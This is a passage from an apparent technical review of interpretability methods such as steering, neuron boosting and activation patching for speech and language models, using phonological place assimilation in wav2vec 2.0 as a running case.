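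To hear the effect of a direction, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's vectors back into audio. They calculated the voicing direction by subtracting the average vector of all the voiceless consonants from the average vector of all the voiced ones. This is probably a cleaner measure of voicing than one pair of sounds. Directions calculated from single pairs had a similarity of only about 0.5 to those from the full set, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

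They then added the direction to the frames of one sound, at strengths between −5 and 5, in 3,000 utterances. For [b], negative strengths delayed the start of voicing, as in a [p], and positive ones moved it earlier, eventually into the silence before the lips open. All eight features they tested changed the acoustics in the expected direction. The acoustics changed smoothly with strength, but some of the changes leveled off when a sound already had the feature. For example, a voiced consonant could not become much more voiced.

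These are good dose-response curves for a feature, but they could arise without a rule. Choi and colleagues added the direction in WavLM's last layer, so no later layer of the speech model could respond to the neighbouring sounds. Adding a lip-sound direction to the /n/ of "clean spoon" could well produce an [m] even if the model had not learned assimilation, because the experimenter would have inserted the surface form directly.

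To drive the rule, the experimenter should change the trigger and leave the nasal unchanged. In "plee[m] tea", this means adding a lip-sound direction to the frames of the [t] at an early layer, then measuring L in the frames of the [m]. If the recogniser uses the rule, L should rise because the next consonant now looks like a [p]. Since a frame also encodes its neighbours, the experimenter could instead boost the direction for "the next sound is a lip sound" within the [m]. Boosting "the previous sound is a lip sound" would be a good control, because English place assimilation depends on the following consonant.

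Feature directions can also overlap. In Choi and colleagues' data, the directions for nasal and voiced consonants point partly the same way, so boosting one also partly boosts the other. The researchers caution that a direction may capture a consistent difference in sound rather than a phonological category. They also used only one vocoder design, which may have shaped some of the effects.

### Steering the choice between "a" and "an"

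Kim and Lee changed the trigger, but in text models. The English article is "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. This depends on the sound of the next word, but it is only a partial analogue of assimilation because it is a choice between two forms.

Spelling usually predicts whether a word takes "a" or "an", so the researchers first had to separate sound from spelling. They trained a linear classifier on roughly 9,000 words in which sound and spelling agree, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the classifier's direction from the word vectors, a new classifier could not find the distinction. The models seem to encode this property of words along a single direction.

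To test generalisation, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial trigger words for each model, using the same method as for their Turkish stems. They inserted each word into a Chinese sentence that the model had to translate into English. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an", so the prompt didn't indicate which article to use. As the vector moved from the consonant side to the vowel side, the preferred article changed from "a" to "an". The preference for "an" was weaker, perhaps because "a" is much more common in English. Since the words are artificial, the change in article is strong evidence that the models generalise.

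The same change had little consistent effect on the models' yes-or-no answers about whether the invented word began with a vowel sound. The direction that drives the article evidently doesn't control everything a model can report about pronunciation. Asking a speech model to describe the sounds it received could therefore mislead an experimenter about its rules.

In ordinary text, the model must choose the article before it writes the next word. Kim and Lee trained a linear map from the model's state at that point to its state one step later, when it predicts the next word. In late layers, the actual next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, so the earlier state already contained information about that word. They then used the map in reverse to find the sound direction at the earlier step, and clamped the state's value along that direction to its average for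 the other article.

They applied this clamp to 1,000 cases where the model would have chosen "a" and 1,000 where it would have chosen "an". The clamp reversed 84 to 90% of the choices at the best layers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, it reversed 92.5% of choices from "an" to "a" and 79.7% from "a" to "an", an average of 86.1%. Similar experiments reversed 74.9% of choices between French *le* or *la* and *l'*, and 66.3% of those between Italian *un* and *uno*.

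An average from real sentences lies within the model's normal range, at least along the clamped direction, so general breakdown is a less likely explanation here than with the extreme values in Beguš's experiments. But the flip rate counts only the article. If the model switches from "a" to "an" because it now predicts "apple" instead of "banana", the rule is working normally and only the predicted word has changed. If it still predicts "banana", it has over-applied "an". The experiment shows that information about the upcoming sound can drive the choice of article, but it doesn't isolate a component that performs the rule.

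### Boosting tone of voice in audio-language models

*Represented but Ignored* has the most detailed dose-response data from models that receive speech, though it studies tone of voice rather than a phonological rule. The researchers asked four audio-language models to tell apart recordings with the same or nearly the same words by their delivery, as a question or a statement, happy or sad, neutral or angry. The models often failed, even when the correct answer could be read from a late layer.

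At that layer, the researchers added the difference between the two classes' average activity:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

They changed only the final position, from which the model produces its answer, and calculated the averages from separate recordings. They then measured how much each unit of α changed the log-odds between the two answers. This slope was positive in all 18 combinations of model and contrast, ranging from 0.29 to 3.20. In one case, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 37% of angry recordings without a boost, 76% at α = 1 and all of them at α = 2.

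At high strengths, the boost switched some recordings from the opposite class to the boosted answer, which is the equivalent of over-applying a rule. The paper concludes that the boost biases the model towards an answer without selectively restoring correct decisions. This shows that the direction can drive the output, but the percentage of angry recordings recognised doesn't measure how many neutral ones the model now gets wrong. A model that always answered "angry" would also recognise every angry recording.

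When the researchers instead patched in the final position's activity from a matched recording of the opposite class, all 36 average shifts went in the predicted direction. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal, this replacement had almost no effect at the first layer but moved the log-odds by 0.47 to 3.38 at the late layer. Replacing the activity at every position in the late layer gave less consistent results. In one case, it pushed Phi-4 towards "question" whether the replacement came from a question or a statement.

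The early-layer control shows that swapping activity is not enough by itself to change the answer. But this control is easy to pass. The final position holds the same piece of the prompt in both runs and has probably taken in little of the audio by the first layer, so the swap may barely change the activity there. A random change of the same magnitude at the late layer would be a harder test, and the paper doesn't report one.

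A failed boost can be misleading, as it was for another of the models, DeSTA2.5-Audio. The model labeled every recording a statement, and adding the average difference did not produce a single "question" even at α = 8. Yet patching in activity from a question moved the log-odds by 7.15, about 25 times as much as one unit of α. The researchers also boosted 54 features found by a sparse autoencoder, adding to each the difference between its averages for questions and statements. At strength 1, this raised the model's recognition of questions from 3% to 100%. The layer could clearly influence the answer, so the first boost failed because of the direction chosen. Likewise, an assimilation boost that has no effect would not prove that the layer plays no part in the rule.

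### Multiplying neurons and checking what else changes

In *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) boosted individual neurons in the audio encoders of three models. They ran each recording and a matching stretch of noise through the encoder, and scored every neuron by its highest activity on the recording minus its highest activity on the noise. They multiplied the activity of the 50 to 200 top-scoring neurons, at most 0.12% of the neurons in the encoder, by 12 or 16, depending on the model.

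In the test recordings, the voice conflicted with the words. In one, a man's voice says "As a female, I feel empowered to share my story", and the model has to identify the speaker's gender. The table gives the average accuracy over ten such tasks, which also cover age, emotion and pitch.

| Neurons multiplied | Audio-Flamingo-3 | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 7.6% | 21.2% |
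| The same number, chosen at random | 13.2% | 7.8% | 24.6% |
| A whole layer | 12.4% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| Top-scoring neurons | 38.8% | 29.0% | 30.9% |

The whole layer in the third row contains the largest share of the top-scoring neurons, and the researchers chose its gain separately. Multiplying everything in that layer did not help, so the improvement depends on which neurons the experimenter selects. The random control has the same weakness as the one in Kawamura and colleagues' lesion experiment, because it matched the selected neurons in number but not in activity.

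Guessing could also plausibly explain the improvement. Nine of the tasks have four options and one has two, so random answers would average 27.5%, and the boosted Qwen2.5-Omni scored only slightly more. Its original score was so low because it usually chose the answer that the words suggested, so a boost that merely disrupted this habit would raise accuracy.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change disruption alone could explain. The boost reduced how often Qwen2.5-Omni chose the misleading answer from 76.9% to 48.1%. If the model had kept its old behaviour on 42% of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would have chosen the misleading answer equally often, but its accuracy would have been only about 19%, ten percentage points below the actual result. Those ten points are better evidence that the model made more use of the voice. The same calculation leaves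 about 15 points for Audio-Flamingo-3 and six for Kimi-Audio.

A model's average score can also rise while its accuracy on one task falls sharply. Kimi-Audio's overall score rose by almost ten points, but its accuracy on emotion fell from 83.5% to 18.0%. A test of assimilation should therefore report results for the boosted rule, other rules and ordinary transcription separately.

In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) used this kind of comparison for emotion recognition in the same three models. For each emotion, they selected 0.5% of the neurons in the MLPs of the language-model part and multiplied their activity by 1 + α. With the two best selection methods, accuracy on the targeted emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while accuracy on the others fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points on average.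 Boosting random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Increasing α strengthened the effect on the targeted emotion but also began to affect the others.

Setting the same neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the targeted emotion by 12 to 15 points, several times as much as boosting raised it. The neurons may already have been active enough in most recordings that boosting them added little. For assimilation, non-triggering phrases leave the most room for a boost to work, because the intact model rarely applies the rule there.

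## Swapping activations between two recordings

Zeroing a component's activations, replacing them with averages or boosting them can produce values that no recording would. Activation patching instead takes the new values from a run on a real recording. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues favour such swaps for this reason. For a phonological rule, the two recordings should be a minimal pair, so that the swap changes little besides the rule's trigger.

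### Three runs and one score

Take the spliced recordings "plee[m] pea" and "plee[m] tea". To test one component of a recogniser, the experimenter needs three runs:

1. Run the recogniser on "plee[m] pea", store the component's activity and calculate L. Researchers call this the clean run.
2. Run it on "plee[m] tea" and calculate L. This is the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the recording.
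3. Run it on "plee[m] tea" again, but replace the component's activity at the chosen frames with the stored activity from "plee[m] pea". Let the later layers compute as usual, and calculate L. This is the patched run.

Only the third run has to be repeated for each new component.

As before, L is log(P(*n*) / P(*m*)) at the critical frame. A recogniser gets its probabilities by exponentiating raw scores, called logits, and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The sum cancels in the ratio, so L is the logit of *n* minus the logit of *m*. This makes L useful for CTC models, where the blank may take most of the probability. If the blank has 0.96, *n* 0.03 and *m* 0.01, L is log 3, or about 1.1, the same as with 0.75 for *n* and 0.25 for *m*. The experimenter should still check that the letter appears in the transcript, because L can rise while the blank is more probable than either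 letter.

The recovery fraction puts the patched result on a common scale:

recovery = (L_patched − L_corrupted) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

The denominator is D, the size of the rule's effect in the lesion experiments. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies the same formula to attention heads in a model that combines images and text.

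Suppose L is 1.5 for "plee[m] pea" and −0.5 for "plee[m] tea". The table shows what patching three different heads might do to the "tea" recording.

| Head patched (invented figures) | L_patched | Recovery | Preferred letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 | *m* |
| Head A | 0.9 | 0.7 | *n* |
| Head B | −0.3 | 0.1 | *m* |
| Head C | −0.9 | −0.2 | *m* |

Head A alone restores 70% of the difference, which is enough to change the letter. Head C has a negative recovery because its activity from "pea" makes *n* less likely. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that a known backup head in GPT-2 also had a strongly negative recovery, on sentences where the model must choose the correct one of two names. Recoveries can also exceed 1, and those of separate heads need not add up to 1, so a head's recovery is not its share of the rule.

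When D is close to zero, small changes produce very large fractions. To avoid this, *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026) excludes an item if the model gets the clean run wrong, gets the corrupted run right, or gives the correct answer no more probability in the clean run than in the corrupted run. Pouw and colleagues similarly patch a pair of phrases for which wav2vec 2.0 had compensated only in the triggering context. This selection is reasonable, but it limits the conclusion to phrases where the model already behaves as the rule predicts. A report should state how many pairs the selection removed.

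### Patching in both directions

Copying activity from "pea" into "tea" tests whether the component can induce the rule in a non-triggering context. If it can, the recogniser over-applies the rule and writes *n*. Copying from "tea" into "pea" tests whether the rule needs the component, and success means under-application. The reverse patch is a resample ablation in which the replacement always comes from the matching recording. Its score is the fraction lost:

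loss = (L_clean − L_patched) / (L_clean − L_corrupted)

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) links the two patching directions to sufficiency and necessity in this way. The two directions can give different results because later layers may combine the outputs of several components. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this with logic gates, which apply easily to assimilation. In an AND gate, one head might signal that the next consonant is a lip sound and another that it is not a tongue-tip sound, and later layers restore the /n/ only if they receive both signals. In an OR gate, both heads might signal a lip sound, and either signal is enough for later layers to restore the /n/.

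| Patch to one head (invented figures) | Both heads required | Either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| "pea" into "tea" | L stays at −0.5, recovery 0 | L rises to 1.5, recovery 1 |
| "tea" into "pea" | L falls to −0.5, loss 1 | L stays at 1.5, loss 0 |

Patching only from "pea" into "tea" would miss both heads in the middle column, and patching only in reverse would miss both in the last column. An automated search can miss just one head of a pair. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that patches clean activity into the corrupted run one component at a time and leaves each patch in place if the output does not change. When both heads are required, patching the first has no effect, so the search discards that head but leaves its patch in place. Patching the second head then completes the pair and changes the output, so the search reports only the second.

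In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) found that tests of necessity and sufficiency disagreed. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of symbols, not speech. Each input contains four example strings, either all followed by their first symbol or all followed by their last, and the model has to continue the pattern for a fifth string. The corrupted inputs keep the same strings, but the four examples follow the other pattern.

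Some models were trained mainly on the copy-last task early in training. When the researchers replaced the second layer's attention output with its average, these models still got 99.1% of copy-last items right. Yet restoring clean inputs to that attention during a corrupted run recovered 100% of the lost accuracy. The attention could do the task but was not necessary, because the second layer's MLP could get the answer from the first layer's output.

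### Frames and layers

The experimenter can patch the single frame where the recogniser writes the letter, all the frames of the [m], or the whole following word. The right choice depends on the layer. In a spliced pair, the audio before the join is identical, so the frames of the [m] start out almost the same in both runs, except near the join and for the effect of the convolution at the Transformer's entrance. Swapping them in the first layer should therefore do very little. In later layers, as attention brings in information about the next consonant, swapping them should have more effect and swapping the frames of the [p] should have less. Repeating the swaps at each layer can show roughly where the information moves from the trigger to the nasal.

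*From Correlation to Cause* maps such a transfer in GPT-2. Patching the position of the correct name gave positive recovery throughout the network, but the final position, where the model produces its answer, became important only in the last two layers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which also studies text models, patches all the positions where the two inputs have different tokens and, in a separate test, all the other positions. It has to leave out corruptions that change the number of tokens because the positions in the two inputs must match, just as paired recordings must line up frame by frame.

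Patching at the end of the network can succeed whether or not the model has a rule. The output layer of a CTC recogniser processes each frame separately, so if the experimenter replaces the entire vector at the critical frame just before that layer, the frame's output must match the clean run and recovery must be 1.

A milder version of this problem affects *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), which studies audio-language models that fail to recall how something sounded earlier in a conversation. The researchers took the activity at the final position of a successful run, from the layer where a probe read the information best, and inserted it into a failed run with the same correct answer. In two Qwen models, inserting it at the same layer or up to four layers later corrected many answers, while inserting it eight layers earlier improved accuracy by at most seven percentage points. The later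 layers could evidently use the information, but the final position may already have held the answer. If so, the patch supplied the answer rather than restoring the model's memory of the sound.

Patching more positions doesn't necessarily give a clearer result, as *Represented but Ignored* showed with full-sequence swaps. In a test of a rule about speech sounds, a patch that covers the whole next word also copies that word's vowel, its timing and any trace of the edit.

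### What to copy from an attention head

At frame *i*, a head computes

o_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

The weight w_ij determines how much frame *j* contributes, and the value vector v_j carries that frame's information. The head calculates the weights by comparing a query vector from frame *i* with a key vector from each frame *j*. Replacing the output o_i at the [m] changes both the weights and the information, while replacing only the value vectors at the next consonant keeps the receiving run's weights.

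Suppose a head gives the next consonant a weight of 0.6 before [p] and 0.1 before [t], and the value's "lip sound" signal is 5 for [p] and 1 for [t]. The head then contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 before [p] and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 before [t]. Copying only the value into the "tea" run gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and copying only the weight gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Copying the output gives the full 3, so a test of the values alone would make an important head look minor.

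Bruijns and colleagues' copying experiment shows how large the difference can be. They separately restored the queries, keys and values in the second layer's attention and measured how much accuracy returned. The table compares models trained on one task first with models trained on equal amounts of both tasks throughout.

| Activity restored | One task first: copy-first | One task first: copy-last | Equal mix: copy-first | Equal mix: copy-last |
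|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the MLP | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the models trained on an equal mix, the keys accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the two patterns differed almost entirely in how attention weighted the symbols, rather than in the content it moved. Patching only the values would have missed this difference. In the other models, the results for keys and MLP input varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 21 to 37 percentage points, so results from a single trained network could be misleading about the training method.

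### When the other recording is noise or silence

The largest patching experiments on speech recognisers have not used minimal pairs. Glazer and colleagues patched Whisper and Qwen2-Audio with activity from white noise, using a formula that allows a partial swap:

a′ = (1 − α)·a_original + α·a_reference

Researchers applied activation patching to sentences in which the models had transcribed a likely word instead of the spoken one, such as "rice" for "lice".

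| Result | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors tested | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored by some patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored by a patch in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored by a patch in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

White noise contains no "lice", so the patch cannot have supplied the missing word. It must have weakened whatever favoured "rice", so the experiment, much like an ablation, tests what the error depends on. The result is good evidence that the encoder contributes to contextual errors, but weaker evidence for any particular component. The researchers searched every component in both halves of the model, and with so many attempts, some disruptions could change a close decision by chance. Running the same search on sentences the model had transcribed correctly would show how often noise turns a right word into a wrong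 one.

Glazer and colleagues used ordinary speech as the reference to study another kind of error, in which Whisper repeats a phrase over and over. They collected 102 Japanese and English recordings prone to this error. In each decoder layer, they intervened on self-attention, the feed-forward block, and cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the encoder's output. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Interventions on the other two parts had no measurable effect. Intervening on a single head in layer 18, out of 640 that the researchers count in the decoder, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

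Layer 18 added little to layer 23 even though one head in layer 18 was effective alone, so the two layers probably affect many of the same recordings. A loop may need both layers, as in the example where two heads are required. The figures count loops that stopped, whether or not the transcripts were correct.

Chen and colleagues tested audio-language models that had to name an animal, an emotion, a language or the speaker's gender. They replaced the audio with silence, then restored activations from the original audio at all the text positions, one layer at a time. In two Qwen models, recovery stayed near zero until the final third of the network, while in two DeSTA models it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15. Voxtral recovered earlier for some attributes. When they patched one position at a time, the last position gave the most recovery.

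Silence keeps the number of audio positions the same, but it removes the words, the voice and the emotion together, so the curves show where information from the audio affects the answer without separating these kinds of information. To find where a model uses the next consonant's place of articulation, an experimenter would need a second recording that differs only in that consonant.

### Replacing a whole layer in a brain-to-speech decoder

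In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) patched in both directions. Their model receives recordings from electrodes inside a participant's brain and predicts a spectrogram of speech. The participant spoke sentences aloud, mimed them silently and imagined saying them. The experiment concerns these ways of speaking, not a phonological rule.

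Maghsoudi and Mishra scored the model by the correlation between the predicted and true spectrograms, where 1 is perfect. Without patching, it scored 0.752 for spoken sentences and 0.725 for imagined ones. Putting the activity from a spoken run into an imagined run raised the imagined score to 0.954, and the reverse swap lowered the spoken score to 0.177. They conclude that the internal activity from speaking is both sufficient and necessary for good decoding.

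This conclusion is too strong, because they replaced a whole layer and the later layers received no other input. Their formula for the patched output contains only the donor's activity. The patched run must therefore give the same output as an ordinary run on the donor, as it does when one replaces the last vector of a CTC recogniser. If the two figures are comparable, it should also score about 0.752, not 0.954.

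The partial patches suggest they are not. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the convolutional layer's 64 channels in a spoken run with activity from imagined speech, the score was still 0.932 to 0.940. The intact model probably scored around 0.95 on spoken sentences in these experiments, whatever the reason for the lower baseline. We can roughly estimate what each part contributes by using 0.954 as the clean score and 0.177 as the corrupted score.

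| Part replaced | Spoken into imagined: score | Estimated recovery | Imagined into spoken: score | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the convolutional channels | 0.503–0.659 | 42–62% | 0.932–0.940 | 2–3% |
| A third of the recurrent layer's time steps | 0.402–0.450 | 29–35% | 0.686–0.698 | 33–34% |

On this estimate, restoring any quarter of the channels recovers about half the difference, but removing it has almost no effect, as expected if the channels duplicate much of each other's information. By contrast, each third of the time steps accounts for about a third of the score, whether it is restored or removed. The output layer seems to convert each time step separately, so patching a third of them amounts to splicing a third of one predicted spectrogram into the other.

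The comparisons with random channels are more informative than the whole-layer swap. For imagined speech, Maghsoudi and Mishra kept the 16 most effective channels from the matching spoken sentence and filled the rest with activity from a different sentence. Decoding scored 0.666, against 0.564 with 16 random channels. When they patched imagined activity into spoken sentences instead, both versions scored 0.575, so the choice of channels made no measurable difference in that direction.

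### Swapping a few directions between matched clips

Peng and Nuchged (2026) used much closer pairs in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. In each pair, the same speaker says the same words in two different emotions, and the model has to choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. They tested five speech language models on two collections of acted speech. They intervened only at the position that produces the answer, so the recordings did not need to match in timing.

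They replaced only part of the vector at that position:

h′ = h_r + P_S(h_d − h_r)

Here h_r is the vector in the receiving run, h_d is the vector from the donor clip, and P_S keeps only the part of their difference that lies along a chosen set of directions S. There were three sets, each with four directions. The first came from the output layer's weights for the four answer words. The second lay outside those directions and contained the ones most useful to a classifier for recognising emotion. The third was random.

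Peng and Nuchged counted how often the answer changed at all, and how often it changed to the donor's emotion. A general disruption can change the answer, but a change to the donor's emotion is evidence that the swap transferred the emotion. Swapping the answer-word directions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than swapping random directions. It also significantly increased changes to the donor's emotion in eight of the ten combinations of model and collection. Swapping the classifier's directions changed the answer at most 2.1 points more often than swapping random ones, and significantly increased changes to the donor's emotion in only one combination. Yet a classifier could recognise the emotion from three of these directions with 48 to 95% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%.

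This result shows the gap between what a probe can detect and what the model uses, in an unusually well-matched design. The answer-word directions have a built-in advantage because, close to the output, they determine the choice almost directly. The random set is also an easy comparison, since four random directions among thousands contain very little of the difference between two clips. A random change of equal magnitude would be a stricter control. The researchers also replaced the full vector to confirm that the later layers could respond to a change at that point.

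The classifier's directions transferred emotion in only one combination, Qwen2-Audio on the smaller collection. Their influence there peaked at layer 20 and weakened towards the output. The swap at layer 20 moved the answer scores towards the donor's emotion by 0.19 on average, usually too little to change the model's answer. Counting only changed answers would have missed most of the effect, which is a good reason to measure L as well as the transcript when testing assimilation.

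### Replacing one sound in a word

A swap can also fail because the experimenter has misjudged how the model stores the information. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* tried to replace one sound in the word-repetition network from the lesion experiments, which receives phoneme symbols rather than audio. The network's encoder compresses a word into a single state of 256 numbers, and its decoder reproduces the word's phonemes from that state. An edit succeeds only if the decoder produces exactly the intended word. For example, changing the /n/ in "ant" to /s/ should produce "ast".

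One method assumes that each position in the word has its own set of directions, and overwrites that set with activity from another word containing the desired sound. The other adds the difference between the two sounds:

z′ = z + φ(p) ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

In this formula, z is the state, x_old and x_new represent the two sounds, and φ(p) adjusts the change for position p. The "onion" version of φ mainly varies the size of the change with position, and the "spiral" version also rotates its direction.

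| Edit | Real word changed to an invented one | Invented word changed to a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, separate directions for each position | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Swap, separate directions for each pair of positions | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Addition, onion version | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Addition, spiral version | 72.3% | 92.7% |

The failed swaps suggest that the positions share directions, so there is no separate slot to overwrite. The state still seems to contain the sound's identity, because adding a suitable vector usually changes it. Training made this additive edit more likely to work, since the researchers adjusted φ to make the decoder produce the target words as often as possible. But φ depends only on position, and the same settings had to work for many different words.

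Success also depended on whether the new word resembled English. For the spiral version, the success rate rose from 72.2% to 86.6% when the researchers left out invented words with three-sound sequences that never occurred in training. The unedited network could repeat all the words in the test, so rare sequences make the edit itself less reliable. A patch meant to induce a sound rule in a context that doesn't trigger it often aims to produce such an unusual sequence. If the patch fails, the component may still carry the rule, so the experimenter should compare the result with a patch that aims for an equally unusual sequence but doesn't involve the rule.

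### One rule, ablated and patched

The second half of Bruijns and colleagues' paper comes closest to the full design for testing a rule. It uses small four-layer transformers trained from scratch on an artificial language whose tokens stand for words and short phrases. The sentences describe people, as in "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris". A grammar determines which kinds of phrase may follow one another, and five separate rules link details about the person, such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder".

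The researchers tested each rule with 50 unfinished sentences that they had kept out of training, such as "This person is named Bob and works as a". To ablate the link to the trigger, they set the attention from the final token to "Bob" to zero in one layer and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1:

w′_j = w_j / (1 − w_Bob)

This removes one route for one piece of information and keeps the remaining attention weights in proportion to each other. In the early layers, it increased under-application, where the models fail to apply the rule. The effect became progressively smaller in later layers.

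For the patch, the researchers changed "Bob" to "Alice" so that the rule no longer applied. They then replaced the attention output at the final token with the output from the "Bob" sentence. Patching an early layer made "builder" much more probable. This resembles over-application, in which a rule's result appears without its trigger. Neither intervention increased the rate of ungrammatical completions, which stayed close to zero.

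The paper also compared two training schedules with the same total amount of rule-breaking text. In one, the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during training, and in the other it stayed at 40%. Both schedules ended with a period of training on rule-following text only. Across 20 runs per schedule, models trained on the rising schedule, which saw mostly rule-following sentences early on, depended more on first-layer attention in both the ablation and patching tests.

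The design is a useful template for a speech experiment because the researchers know the rule, change only its trigger, use both ablation and patching at the same layer, and count a separate kind of error. In a speech recogniser, the ablation would cut the attention from the frames of the [m] to those of the [p]. The patch would copy the attention output at the [m] from "plee[m] pea" into "plee[m] tea". Accuracy on the surrounding words could replace grammaticality as the separate measure.

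Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge that their patch doesn't isolate information about the trigger, and the copied output might already contain the answer "builder". Any answer it contained would also be a job, so the patched sentence was likely to stay grammatical, which makes the grammar check less convincing for the patch than for the ablation. Their rules are also simpler than assimilation, because each links one particular value to another and a model could store it as a pair. A speech version of the experiment should therefore take the patched activity from one word and test it on others, with several lip sounds as triggers. If activity from "plee[m] pea" also restores the /n/ of another invented word before "tea", that activity is less likely to carry only the answer for "pleen".

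## How wav2vec 2.0 recovers sounds changed by place assimilation

Bruijns and colleagues' transformers learned rules over symbols. Pouw and colleagues instead used matched recordings and activation patching to study a real phonological rule in a speech recogniser, a version of wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They first measured how often the model recovers the underlying consonant in phrases such as "clea[m] pan", then looked for the parts of the model responsible.

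### Two accounts of compensation

The tests come from research on human listeners, where two accounts of compensation compete. On the lexical account, a listener matches the sounds against a stored list of words and tolerates small mismatches. Lahiri and Marslen-Wilson argued that the stored words leave out some phonetic detail, so that one entry fits several pronunciations. "Cleam" is then close enough to "clean" whatever word comes next. On the phonological account of Gaskell, Hare and Marslen-Wilson, listeners know the rule and consider whether the next sound could have caused the change, so they should recover the /n/ of "clea[m] pan" more readily than the /n/ of "clea[m] spoon".

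Experiments on people mostly favour the phonological account. Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson found that people recognised "wicked" faster in "wicke[b] prank" than in "wicke[b] game", because a following [p] can turn /d/ into [b] and a following [g] cannot. Other researchers have found similar effects in several languages. But listeners also use traces of the original consonant when the change is incomplete, and the meaning of the sentence when the result is ambiguous.

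Jiang, Dunbar and colleagues, in *Modelling Perceptual Effects of Phonology with ASR Systems*, used an older type of speech recogniser to test how little knowledge compensation requires. They varied whether the recogniser used neighbouring sounds to identify each sound, and how much information it had about likely sound sequences. As Pouw and colleagues describe the results, the versions that used both kinds of context came closest to human listeners, without any information about words or word boundaries. The changed forms were all non-words like "cleam", though, so the experiment did not cover cases like "ru[m]", where the listener has to choose between two real words.

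### Sixteen words in three contexts

Pouw and colleagues took their first set of recordings from a study by Darcy and colleagues. The set has 16 target words, eight ending in /n/, four in /t/ and four in /d/. Each target comes before a triggering word ("clea[m] pan"), a non-triggering word ("clea[m] spoon") and a control word that leaves the consonant unchanged ("clea[n] fork"). Each phrase appears in three carrier sentences, such as "Please Sarah, can you hand me a clea[m] pan?" That makes 144 recordings, 48 for each condition.

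The speaker pronounced the changed consonants deliberately, so that the change was complete. Because the changed forms were non-words, a recogniser that relied only on its vocabulary should correct them equally often in both contexts.

The model compensated more often in triggering contexts, but still did so about 40% of the time in non-triggering ones. The table breaks down the published transcripts by consonant. It leaves out transcripts such as "then leaflet" and "wept pants", where the right letter appears in the wrong word.

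| Underlying consonant | Recovered in triggering contexts | Recovered in non-triggering contexts |
|---|---|---|
| /n/ | 16 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| /t/ | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| /d/ | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

In the control condition, the model wrote the right consonant in 47 of 48 transcripts, so it could recognise the words when no sound had changed.

The 48 recordings in each condition contain only 16 different words, so comparing by word is safer than comparing by recording. The model recovered nine words more often in the triggering context and none more often in the non-triggering one. If context made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 256 chance of all nine differing in the same direction.

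The model wrote "clean spoon" as reliably as "clean pan", so "clean" is, surprisingly, not one of the nine. It also recovered "own" and "green" in every sentence, and it never recovered "tan", "plain" or "sad". Half of the difference between the two conditions comes from "lean", "mad" and "red", which it recovered in every triggering sentence but in none of the non-triggering ones.

The model has probably learned some vocabulary, which would help explain the 40%. It sometimes replaced a non-word with the wrong real word, writing "wept" for "we[p]" (wet) and "playing" for "plai[ŋ]" (plain). Pouw and colleagues point out that the model might instead have been undoing other sound changes, such as the weakening of the [t] in "wept". A general preference for the letter *n* cannot fully explain the result, because the model also restored /t/ in six of 12 non-triggering recordings.

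*Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR* (Dawid, 2026) found little sign of vocabulary in the model's internal activity. It tested series of sounds between [d] and [t] at the beginning of "dash" and "task". People tend to hear an ambiguous sound like these as whichever consonant makes a real word. In the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, the final layer showed a modest shift in that direction, and the layer before it showed the reverse. The experiment used only two word frames and one speaker, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

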